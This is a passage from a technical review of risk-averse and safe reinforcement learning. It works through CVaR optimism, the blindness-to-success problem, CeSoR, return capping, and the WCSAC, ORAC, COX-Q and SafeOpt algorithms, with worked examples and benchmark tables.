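Suppose an action returns 0, 10 or 20 with estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the highest possible return is 20, and $c$ is 1.

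| Tries | Probability moved | Probabilities of 0, 10, 20 | CVaR at level 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimism | 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.19, 0.5, 0.31 | 2.4 |

If the agent also has a well-known action with a CVaR of 5, it will prefer the uncertain action until it has tried that action about 178 times. It then switches to the known action, which is the better choice under its cautious objective. Without optimism, the agent would have rejected the uncertain action from the start.

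The square root comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an estimated distribution is likely to be from the true one. Keramati and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $c$, the method's estimate of a given policy's CVaR is at least as high as the true value at every α simultaneously. They have no such proof for an agent that changes its policy as it learns. Picking the action with the highest CVaR at each step can also fail to maximize the CVaR of total return, according to counterexamples cited in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

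### Machines and simulated patients

Keramati and colleagues first tested the method on a machine that ages through 25 states. Replacing the machine ends the episode, at a cost that falls from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. Keeping it running in the last state costs only 8 on average, but the cost varies widely. The best policy for CVaR at level 25% is therefore to wait until the last state and then replace the machine. A learner that chose between the two actions at random would reach that state about once in 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent quickly learned the best policy because its optimism about later states raised its estimates of the actions that lead to them.

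The other two tests were medical simulations. In one, the agent chose HIV drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days, and the optimistic version learned much faster than two agents that explored by sometimes acting at random. In the other, it chose insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. Keramati and colleagues tuned the algorithms on one simulated adult and tested them on three others, with ten runs each. They also counted the episodes during training in which a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low:

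| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Keramati and colleagues attribute the reduction to the agent learning a safe policy sooner. The comparison shows that directed exploration can do less harm than choosing doses at random, but none of the agents tried to avoid harm while learning, so it doesn't show that optimism is safer than caution.

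### Blindness to success

Optimism helps an agent reach a good outcome, but the learning rule must also make use of it. The standard way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of $N$ episodes and update the policy on the worst share α of them:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, $q$ is the return at the upper edge of the worst share, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the actions in episode $\tau_i$ more likely. Because $R_i-q$ is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely.

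Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes in a maze, with α at 5%. In five of them it reaches the goal by a safe route and gets a return of 2. In the other 95 it wanders and gets −32. The five worst episodes are all failures, so $q$ is −32, every $R_i-q$ is zero, and the policy doesn't change despite the five successes. Even 95 successes would not help, because the remaining five failures would fill the worst 5%. With 96 successes, $q$ would rise to 2 and the update would begin to discourage failure.

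Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. The CVaR objective favours the safe route, which yields 2 instead of −32, so the stagnation comes from the learning rule. They prove that if a share β > α of returns is tied for worst, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates is at most $n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per batch. With α at 5%, β at 25% and 400 episodes per batch, that is less than one in 10 million over a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely, because batches with unusually few worst-case returns become rarer.

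### CeSoR's schedule and sampler

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, has two parts. One is a schedule that sets the share of episodes used at update $m$ out of $M$:

$$\alpha'_m=\max\Big\{\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big\}.$$

With 250 updates and a target of 5%, the learner starts with all episodes, uses the worst 52.5% at update 100, and reaches the worst 5% at update 200. In the example, using all 100 episodes raises $q$ to 2. Each failure then gets a weight of −34 and each success gets 0, so the policy shifts towards the successes. But the policy must improve at least as fast as the schedule tightens. If 60% of episodes still fail when the learner is using only the worst 52.5%, the update is zero again.

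The other part is a sampler that controls the training conditions, such as how often a guard appears in the maze. After each batch, it finds the conditions behind the worst returns and makes them more common. In most experiments, a fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions, in case the dangers change as the policy changes. CeSoR reweights the episodes to correct for this distortion. If the sampler raises a guard's probability from 20% to 60%, each episode with a guard counts a third as much and each one without a guard counts double.

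Both the schedule and the sampler were necessary in the maze. Its short route passes a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and deducts 32 points on average, while a longer route avoids the zone. With the schedule alone, the agent learned to take the short route, which has the better average return, and had stopped trying the long one by the time the schedule restored risk aversion. With the sampler alone, the agent remained blind to success. The sampler probably helps by giving more accurate estimates of rare penalties while the agent still tries both routes, since the weights roughly cancel the effect of the extra guards on the average.

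### Three benchmarks

| Method in the maze | Average return | CVaR at level 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral learner | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR learner | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard learner avoided the guard by never reaching the goal. At one point it took the long route in up to half of its training episodes, but its updates never used those episodes. Starting the learner from a trained risk-neutral policy only encouraged the short route. CeSoR's average return was 2 points lower than the risk-neutral learner's, but its return in the worst 5% of cases was 56 points higher.

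In the driving test, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost at the 1% level was 28% lower than the baselines'. CeSoR kept a larger distance and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral driver had. The standard CVaR learner did worse than the risk-neutral one even on CVaR.

The last test was allocating computer servers to handle requests, which surged suddenly once in 72 episodes on average. CeSoR's CVaR cost at the 1% level was 44% lower than the risk-neutral learner's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR learner's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral learner's and 33% lower than the standard CVaR learner's. The standard CVaR learner kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more during a surge.

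### Learning from success without a risk-neutral phase

CeSoR begins by optimising the average return. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) argue that the policy may then get stuck at the risk-neutral solution if it differs a lot from the CVaR-optimal one. Their method keeps every episode and maximises the average of $\min(R,C)$, so any return $R$ above the cap $C$ counts as $C$. They prove that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if $C$ equals the α-quantile of that policy's returns.

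In the maze example, the safe route always returns 2, so the right cap is 2. Suppose a shortcut returns 12 in 80% of episodes and −30 in the rest. Its plain average is 3.6, which beats the safe route. Capping returns at 2 lowers the shortcut's average to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4.4 and leaves the safe route's at 2. A failure still falls 32 below the cap. The learner can therefore learn from successes and still prefer the safe route, without a risk-neutral phase.

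In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six return-capping runs found the CVaR-optimal route. A CVaR version of PPO found it in two of six runs, and the standard learner never reached the goal. But the correct cap is usually unknown, so the algorithm estimates it during training and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum. In the mazes, setting this minimum to the theoretically correct value led to the risky short route, while a much lower one worked. In a lunar landing task, the researchers had to base the minimum on a risk-neutral policy, so the method still included a separate 400,000-step phase to train it.

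Luo and colleagues keep a risk-neutral policy throughout training and mix it with an adjustable one:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s).$$

The weight $w(s)$ determines how often the agent follows the adjustable policy $\pi'$ instead of the risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ in state $s$. In the maze task, the agent needed the adjustable policy mainly near the start, where the routes divide. With this method, the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant also learned to move away from a risky region, while the standard learner stayed near its starting point. The method suits tasks that need caution in only a few states. In Mead and colleagues' landing task, where the cautious and risk-neutral policies steer in opposite directions, the mixture became risk-neutral.

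*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds another update to the usual CVaR update and uses neither the cap nor the second policy. The quantile at level β is the return that a share β of episodes fall below, and CVaR at level α is the average of all quantiles from 0 to α. The added update raises these quantiles. It can use every recorded step, including steps from successful episodes, because the quantiles at one state depend on those at the next through a Bellman-like equation. Designers can phase out the added update at the end of training.

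Over ten seeds, this method converged quickly to the safe route in a maze and was the only one tested that nearly always landed on the safe side in a landing task. Return capping earned high returns in the maze but did not always find the safe route. The comparison may understate how well return capping can perform, because Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap, which had worked badly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their quantile update converges from any starting point. Neither group tested CeSoR, so the results don't show whether its sampler would have prevented the failures that Mead and colleagues expect from a risk-neutral phase.

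With return capping or quantile gradients, a learner can use its successes without first optimising the average, but only if some successes occur. A learner that reaches the last state of the machine problem once in 17 million episodes needs better exploration, such as the optimistic method of Keramati and colleagues.

### Other schedules

*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a schedule that started risk-seeking and moved to the target risk level sped up learning and improved final performance, although overly long schedules made performance worse. *DRL-ORA* (2023) replaces the fixed schedule with one that adapts to epistemic uncertainty, and it also favours low risk aversion at the start.

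*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) adapted CeSoR's schedule to language models that had to continue hostile text without toxicity or turn negative film reviews positive. The models had already been trained on good examples, so that successes were common, and fine-tuning used whole batches before concentrating on the worst results. The resulting models outperformed ones trained for average reward, especially on the most difficult prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) trained one model for a range of risk levels α, so that users can choose the level after training. This model performed about as well as models trained separately for each level.

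### Harm during training

A CVaR objective restricts the final policy, but none of these methods limits harm during training. Keramati and colleagues recommend theirs for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". It suits catastrophic outcomes poorly because its operator gives a worst outcome with probability $p$ no weight in the optimistic distribution until the agent has tried the action $(c/p)^2$ times. With $c = 1$, that takes 25 tries and about five bad outcomes if $p$ is 20%, but 10,000 tries and about 100 bad outcomes if $p$ is 1%. An agent that otherwise favors the action may therefore suffer a rare disaster more times than a common one before it takes the danger into account.

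*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) gives optimistic algorithms with proven limits on CVaR regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR, and describes low regret as a guarantee of safe exploration. But a limit on the total permits severe losses early on. CeSoR's sampler deliberately oversamples dangerous conditions. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real car trained in traffic where the cars ahead made more emergency stops would probably crash more often.

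When training can do damage, the opposite schedule may be better. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the agent more cautious when it is uncertain, which is mostly early in training, and less cautious as its policy improves. On a simulated two-legged walker, this agent failed less often throughout training than every alternative tested. By the end, its failure rate was a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of the rate for agents with fixed risk aversion, with similar returns. Early caution did not stall learning on that task, but a walker gets feedback at every step, whereas an agent in the guarded maze learns little until it reaches the goal.

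## ORAC and COX-Q: an optimistic exploration policy beside a risk-averse target policy

ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), an algorithm by McCarthy and colleagues, uses an optimistic exploration policy to gather data and a risk-averse target policy that learns from the data. It takes its risk-averse learner from the earlier Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), and takes from Optimistic Actor-Critic, also an earlier algorithm, a way to explore without changing that learner's objective.

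### WCSAC: a limit on the worst costs

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, added a safety critic to Soft Actor-Critic, the off-policy algorithm inside Recovery RL. For each state, a Soft Actor-Critic policy outputs a mean action and a standard deviation, then draws an action from the bell curve they define. WCSAC trains this policy to maximise

$$Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a),$$

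together with a bonus for randomness. Here $Q_R$ is the predicted future reward, $\Gamma_\alpha$ is the CVaR at level α of the total future cost, and $\lambda$ is the cost weight, an adjustable fine that rises when $\Gamma_\alpha$, rather than the average cost, exceeds the limit $d$.

To compute this CVaR, the critic must predict the whole distribution of future costs. If it assumes a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula is

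$$\Gamma_\alpha=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, the CVaR is 16.4 at level 50% and 24.0 at level 10%. The action therefore meets a limit of 20 at the first level but not at the second.

Many cost distributions don't look like a bell curve. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compared this bell-curve critic with one that learns the quantiles of the distribution directly. In two of three simulated navigation tasks, the bell-curve version exceeded the limit although its cost weight had settled at a small value. Apparently the critic's estimate was below the limit, so the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe. The quantile version, trained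 at level 50%, met the limit in all three tasks. But in the hardest task, where a car has to press buttons among moving obstacles, its return was 0.64, compared with 21.36 for an unconstrained agent. A quantile version without risk aversion had a return of only 1.40, so most of the drop in return came with the cost limit.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a weakness in WCSAC, which sets its cost weight from its own critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low to prevent violations. An overestimate makes the agent too cautious, and it may then avoid the actions that would correct the estimate (the hot stove effect). ORAC mainly addresses overestimation.

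### Moving the mean action

Similar errors can arise without risk aversion, as Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) found for ordinary Soft Actor-Critic in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*. That algorithm trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy that maximises a critic's output tends to choose actions that the critic overvalues. But the lower estimate can still have a false peak, and the policy then concentrates there and rarely samples the more distant actions that would reveal the error. The policy also draws its actions from a symmetric bell curve, so half its samples go in a direction that earlier policies may have already covered.

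Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, leaves the target policy's training alone and changes only how the agent acts. It computes an optimistic estimate, $\hat Q_R$, by adding a multiple of half the gap between the two critics to their average. It then moves the mean action towards higher values of this estimate:

$$\mu_E=\mu_T+\sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}},\qquad g=\nabla_a \hat Q_R(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_T}.$$

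Here $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the target policy's actions, $\mu_E$ is the mean of the exploration policy, and $g$ is the direction in which the optimistic estimate rises fastest. $\delta$ limits the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ. If the action is a single number, the formula moves the mean by $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations in the direction that raises the estimate, however steep the estimate is. The shift is therefore small when the target policy's actions have a narrow spread.

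The agent recomputes the shift at every step. The critics and the target policy still train on the lower estimate, so optimism can affect the target policy only through the data the exploration policy collects. On a simulated humanoid robot, Optimistic Actor-Critic reached a return of 5,033 ± 147, compared with 4,586 ± 117 for Soft Actor-Critic (90% confidence intervals). On four simpler robots, it either did better than Soft Actor-Critic or showed no clear difference. Ciosek and colleagues also tried shifting the mean towards higher values of the *lower* estimate. This version did worse on the humanoid and about as well or slightly worse on the other robots, so optimism mattered mainly on the humanoid, the hardest task.

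### Optimistic about cost as well as reward

ORAC applies the same kind of shift to WCSAC. It has two reward critics and an ensemble of cost critics, with two cost critics in the simplest experiment and five in the others. The critics start from different random weights and learn from the same data, so their estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce.

The optimistic reward estimate is the average of the reward critics plus $\beta_R$ times their standard deviation. Each cost critic predicts a set of quantiles. ORAC averages each quantile across the critics and subtracts $\beta_C$ times the standard deviation. It then averages the lowered quantiles over the worst fraction α to get $\hat\Gamma_\alpha$, a low estimate of the CVaR of cost.

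When exploring, ORAC is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty, which it measures by the disagreement between critics. But it still judges an action by the bad end of the spread of quantiles within a critic, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. So if the critics agree that an action occasionally leads to disaster, ORAC rates the action poorly. Keramati and colleagues' optimistic operator measures epistemic uncertainty by counting how often the agent has tried an action, but ORAC's actions are continuous, so it uses disagreement instead.

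The exploration policy also uses its own cost weight:

$$\bar\lambda=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda-(d-\hat\Gamma_\alpha)\big\}.$$

The weight $\bar\lambda$ falls when the optimistic cost estimate is below the limit, so the agent pursues reward more strongly, and rises when the estimate is above it. ORAC then shifts the mean action in the direction that increases $\hat Q_R-\bar\lambda\,\hat\Gamma_\alpha$.

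For example, suppose the target policy would move a robot straight ahead, and the alternative is to veer right. The cost limit is 5, the learned weight $\lambda$ is 3, and the optimism settings are $\beta_R=3$ and $\beta_C=2$, as in the maze experiment below. Suppose also that the target policy trains on the lower reward estimate and the average cost estimate.

| | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward critics' predictions | 5 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
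| Cost critics' predictions (CVaR) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 |
| Score for the target policy | 5 − 3 × 3 = −4 | 4 − 3 × 5 = −11 |
| Score for exploration | 5 − 1 × 3 = 2 | 8 − 1 × 1 = 7 |

The exploration weight is 3 − (5 − 3) = 1. For veering right, the optimistic reward is 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 and the optimistic cost is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. The target policy still favours going ahead, while the exploration policy shifts to the right. ORAC applies the same principle by following the slope of the score rather than comparing two separate actions. If veering right turns out to cost 3, the critics' estimates will converge to that value, and the target policy may start veering right. If it costs 7, the agent incurs an excessive cost during training to find out.

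A pessimistic cost bound, which some model-based methods use, would change the decision. Veering right would then have a cost of 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 and a score of 8 − 9 = −1, so the robot would keep going ahead. Optimism about cost lets the agent explore actions that may be unsafe, which is why training can be dangerous.

Two details make early exploration bolder than one would expect from the formulas. First, McCarthy and colleagues use $\delta$ itself in place of $\sqrt{2\delta}$ and start it at 4, so with a single action dimension the mean initially moves by four standard deviations, to an action the target policy would almost never choose. They reduce $\delta$ steadily to zero over training, so the two policies gradually merge. Second, $\bar\lambda$ subtracts an amount of cost from a weight, although the two are on different scales. With a limit of 5 and an optimistic cost estimate near zero,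 cost does not affect the shift until the learned weight, which started at zero in the maze experiment, exceeds about 5.

### GuardedMaze

McCarthy and colleagues first tested ORAC in GuardedMaze, the maze Greenberg and colleagues used to demonstrate blindness to success. In McCarthy and colleagues' version, the danger adds to a separate cost instead of reducing the reward. The short route passes through a block that costs 2 if no guard is present and 20 if one is, and the agent cannot see the guard. The long route always costs 4. The agent loses one point of reward per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal.

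The cost limit is 5 and α is 5%. A guard is present 15% of the time, so the short route's average cost is 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7, which is within the limit. In the worst 5% of episodes, its cost is 20, which exceeds the limit. A risk-neutral agent should therefore take the short route, and a risk-averse agent should take the long one.

| Guard present | Algorithm | Runs that learned the long route | Average steps to learn it |
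|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

The risk-neutral algorithm took the short route in every run. When WCSAC failed, the agent stagnated and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think the critic overestimated the cost of the long route.

Each figure comes from ten runs. If the two algorithms were equally good, gaps at least this large would occur about 9% of the time in the first setting and 7% in the second, by Fisher's exact test. Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the other algorithm in 9 of 20, a gap that would occur less than 1% of the time under the same assumption. This is fairly strong evidence that ORAC is more reliable in this maze.

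The evidence that ORAC learns faster is weaker, because the averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. With the more common guard, WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. Those six may have been the easier runs, but ORAC's better average there still comes from avoiding failures.

In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze and did not explore the long route enough, so McCarthy and colleagues added a bonus of 1 in that corner to encourage them to explore the route. ORAC and WCSAC both received the bonus, so the comparison is fair, but the result doesn't show that optimism alone is enough to find the safe route. Placing the bonus required knowing roughly where that route was.

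### Smaller gains on larger tasks

The next tests used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In PointGoal1, a robot has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. In PointButton1, it has to press the right button and avoid both fixed and moving obstacles. McCarthy and colleagues shortened the episodes to 400 steps, set the cost limit to 10, and trained each algorithm ten times at each of two risk levels:

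| Task and level α | WCSAC return | ORAC return | WCSAC cost (CVaR) | ORAC cost (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 50% | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, 25% | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, 50% | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, 25% | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

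Every difference in this table is small relative to the spread between runs, although the paper describes considerable improvements. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs, none of the eight comparisons reaches two standard errors. On average, ORAC met the limit in three of the four settings, two of them narrowly, and WCSAC met it in one. WCSAC had not stagnated on these tasks, so optimistic exploration had less room to help.

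ORAC was also sensitive to its settings. On PointButton1 at level 50%, McCarthy and colleagues tried two other values each of $\beta_C$ and $\beta_R$, with four runs per value. All four alternatives exceeded the limit, with costs between 10.3 and 14.3. Cost was highest with the least optimism about cost. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that stronger optimism can make the final policy safer because the agent collects more useful data about uncertain costs. But they also used the setting that met the limit in the main comparison on the same task, so its advantage may be partly luck.

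The result was clearer in CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use. The agent controls the temperature while trying to draw little power from the grid. Power cuts occur at random, and the agent can prepare for them only by charging a battery. The cost measures discomfort, with a limit of 720 over a simulated month, and α is 5%. ORAC's return was −1,299 ± 57, compared with −1,418 ± 119 for WCSAC. Both met the limit, with CVaR costs of 703 ± 26 and 700 ± 39. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfort band 65% of the time under ORAC and 70% under WCSAC. A risk-neutral agent had a much better return, −606 ± 8, but exceeded the limit with a CVaR cost of 861 ± 27. ORAC therefore closed about 15% of the gap in return between WCSAC and the risk-neutral agent.

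These results describe deployment, since the learning curves show evaluation runs rather than the costs incurred while collecting data. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC, like WCSAC, does not guarantee safe exploration. In future work, they want the agent to switch between optimism and caution depending on whether it is meeting the constraint.

### COX-Q: limiting the cost of exploration

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to keep this kind of exploration within the cost limit during training too. Their algorithm, COX-Q, retains the optimistic shift but checks its direction and length before the agent acts.

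The direction matters because ORAC adds the reward and cost gradients. If the reward gradient is much larger, the sum can point towards higher cost even when the agent is over the cost limit. COX-Q treats a state as safe if the estimated cost is within the limit, and it follows the reward gradient alone in safe states, although the paper's pseudocode keeps the cost term there. In other states, it looks for the direction closest to the original sum that neither lowers the optimistic reward nor raises the optimistic cost.

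Suppose a car's action has two parts, forward speed and steering, and the policy's spread is the same in both. The reward gradient is $g_r=(4,1)$, so speeding up increases the reward a lot and steering increases it a little. The cost gradient is $g_c=(2,-1)$, so speeding up increases the cost and steering reduces it. With a cost weight of 1, the combined direction is $g=g_r-g_c=(2,2)$. Moving that way raises the cost, because $g_c\cdot g=4-2=2$. COX-Q removes the part that does so:

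$$g^*=g-\frac{g_c\cdot g}{g_c\cdot g_c}\,g_c=(2,2)-\tfrac{2}{5}(2,-1)=(1.2,\,2.4).$$

The car now speeds up less and steers more. To first order, the cost stays the same because $g_c\cdot g^*=0$, and the reward still rises. If the direction had lowered the reward instead, COX-Q would have made the corresponding correction for the reward gradient. The actual formula also accounts for differences in the policy's spread between the two parts of the action.

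COX-Q then sets the size of the step using the critics' average cost estimate rather than the optimistic one. If the limit is 10, the current estimate is 8 and a full step would add 5, the agent takes 40% of the step, which brings the estimate to the limit. If the estimate is already 11 and the step would raise it further, the shift is zero and the agent acts from its target policy. Steps that reduce the estimated cost keep their full length. COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step more slowly, shrinking it when the costs recorded in recent training exceed the limit and enlarging it when they are below.

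All of this depends on the cost estimates, which tend to be too low because the policy favors actions whose cost the critics underestimate. COX-Q therefore uses truncated quantile critics, which pool the quantiles from several critics and discard some from one end. It discards the lowest values for cost and the highest for reward. Suppose one cost critic predicts quantiles of 0, 4 and 9 and another predicts 1, 5 and 8. The pooled average is 4.5, and discarding the two lowest values raises it to 6.5, a more cautious estimate.

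In tests on four simulated robots with speed limits, with ten runs each, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the cost limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Li and colleagues also tested their critics without optimistic exploration and with ORAC's exploration method. ORAC's and COX-Q's exploration both raised the cost during training, but COX-Q's kept it within the limit. Most of the improvement in return came from the critics.

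### Three driving scenarios

The driving tasks were a harder test of the exploration rules. In the simulator SMARTS, a car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left across traffic at an intersection or a T-junction without traffic lights. An episode timed out if the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds. The cost limit was almost zero, so the car exceeded it throughout training, and reward and cost often conflicted.

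Li and colleagues had to write their own version of ORAC because its code was not available, and they could not find settings that made the original algorithm stable on these tasks. They gave ORAC's exploration rule the same type of critics as COX-Q, so the comparison mainly concerns exploration. They also switched off COX-Q's slow adjustment of the maximum step, which would have shrunk exploration to nothing. CAL, another off-policy algorithm, estimates costs conservatively and has no optimistic exploration. Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario:

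| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC version | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
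| | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |

In overtaking, the ORAC version had almost twice as many collisions and off-road events in training as COX-Q. Its final policy timed out in 44% of episodes, so optimistic exploration does not always prevent stagnation. Its low number of test collisions is misleading because it collided in 8.7% of the 1,113 episodes that did not time out, while COX-Q collided in 5.0% of its 2,000. Li and colleagues attribute COX-Q's better result to directions that both reduce cost and increase reward.

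COX-Q still had more unsafe events in training than CAL in all three scenarios, but its final policy was safer. In overtaking, it had 121 more collisions and off-road events than CAL in training but 90 fewer in 2,000 test episodes, so the safer policy would offset the extra training events after about 2,700 trips. At the intersection, it had 384 more in training and only ten fewer in the test, so offsetting them would take about 77,000 trips. Whether the extra exploration is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how long the policy will be in use.

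These figures come from one training run per algorithm and scenario, because training took so long. The 2,000 episodes measure each final policy fairly precisely, but they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The 887 timeouts could come from one unlucky run. The difference during training is more convincing, because the ORAC version had 1.9 to 3.2 times as many unsafe events as COX-Q in all three scenarios.

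### When the cost critic is the bottleneck

The choice of exploration rule made little difference in another set of experiments. Li and colleagues ran COX-Q ten times on each of five navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, where costs are sparse because the robot touches a hazard on only a few steps. COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy algorithms, and its costs eventually fell below the limit. But in the tasks where they compared exploration rules, COX-Q's rule, ORAC's rule and no optimistic exploration performed about equally well.

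One reason is that reward and cost rarely conflicted. During the first 200,000 steps, COX-Q had to correct its direction less than 10% of the time, and less than 2% in one task. The other is that the critics underestimated costs early in training, when the robots exceeded the limit in both training and evaluation. Li and colleagues conclude that this bias, rather than the exploration rule, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

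COX-Q's step rule cannot correct the error because it relies on the same critics. If the cost limit is 10 and the true cost of continuing is 14, but the critics estimate 4, COX-Q treats the state as safe and follows the reward. WCSAC's cost weight fails in the same way.

Li and colleagues suggest training the critics more often on the most informative records. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a related measure in OQ-SAC, an algorithm they adapted from ORAC, which draws a quarter of each training batch from the highest-cost 10% of recorded steps. They called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR cost at level 10% was at most 25 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of four tasks with speed limits, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It was never tail-safe on four navigation tasks, where its average CVaR costs were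 between 204 and 468. Oversampling high-cost steps was therefore not enough to ensure tail safety, although these tasks had longer episodes and a stricter definition of the tail than ORAC's original tests.

Their experiments also give reason to doubt that optimism contributes much on easier tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the optimistic shift on two of the speed-limit tasks, the policies were still tail-safe in every run. On one of these tasks, Hopper, where the training budgets matched, the version without the shift had a higher average return. OQ-SAC differs from ORAC in several ways, including a fixed cost weight and a different formula for the shift, so these experiments don't test ORAC directly. They also found that algorithms controlled the tail only on tasks where episodes with both low cost and high return were common. On PointButton1, such episodes made up at most 7% of OQ-SAC's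 evaluation.

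## Model-based methods that are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety

COX-Q exceeded its cost limit early in training because its critics underestimated cost. The methods in this section instead compute an upper bound on cost that should hold with high probability, and let the agent act only where the bound is within the limit. The agent is optimistic inside that region, favouring choices that might earn more reward or provide more information. The region is small at first because the bound is loose where data are scarce, so an agent that only pursues reward can get stuck in it. Much of the design of these algorithms is therefore meant to expand the region.

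### SafeOpt: a safe region that grows

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, consider a problem with no changing state. Physicians want to find the best setting for stimulating a patient's injured spinal cord, but some settings would cause pain. An unknown function $f(x)$ gives the value of setting $x$, and each trial returns a noisy measurement of $f(x)$. Every setting tried must satisfy the safety constraint $f(x)\ge h$. The learner needs at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much $f$ can change per unit of distance between settings.

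Their algorithm, SafeOpt, models $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at every point and gives an uncertainty that is smaller near points already measured. From this it computes a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$. A new setting $x'$ counts as safe if some setting $x$ in the safe set satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two settings.

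Suppose the settings are numbered 0 to 14, comfort must be at least 2, and comfort changes by at most 1 between adjacent settings. Trials at setting 3 show that comfort there is between 4 and 5. Comfort at setting 5 is then at least 4 − 2 = 2, so settings 1 to 5 are safe. Setting 6 might have a comfort of only 1, so SafeOpt does not try it yet.

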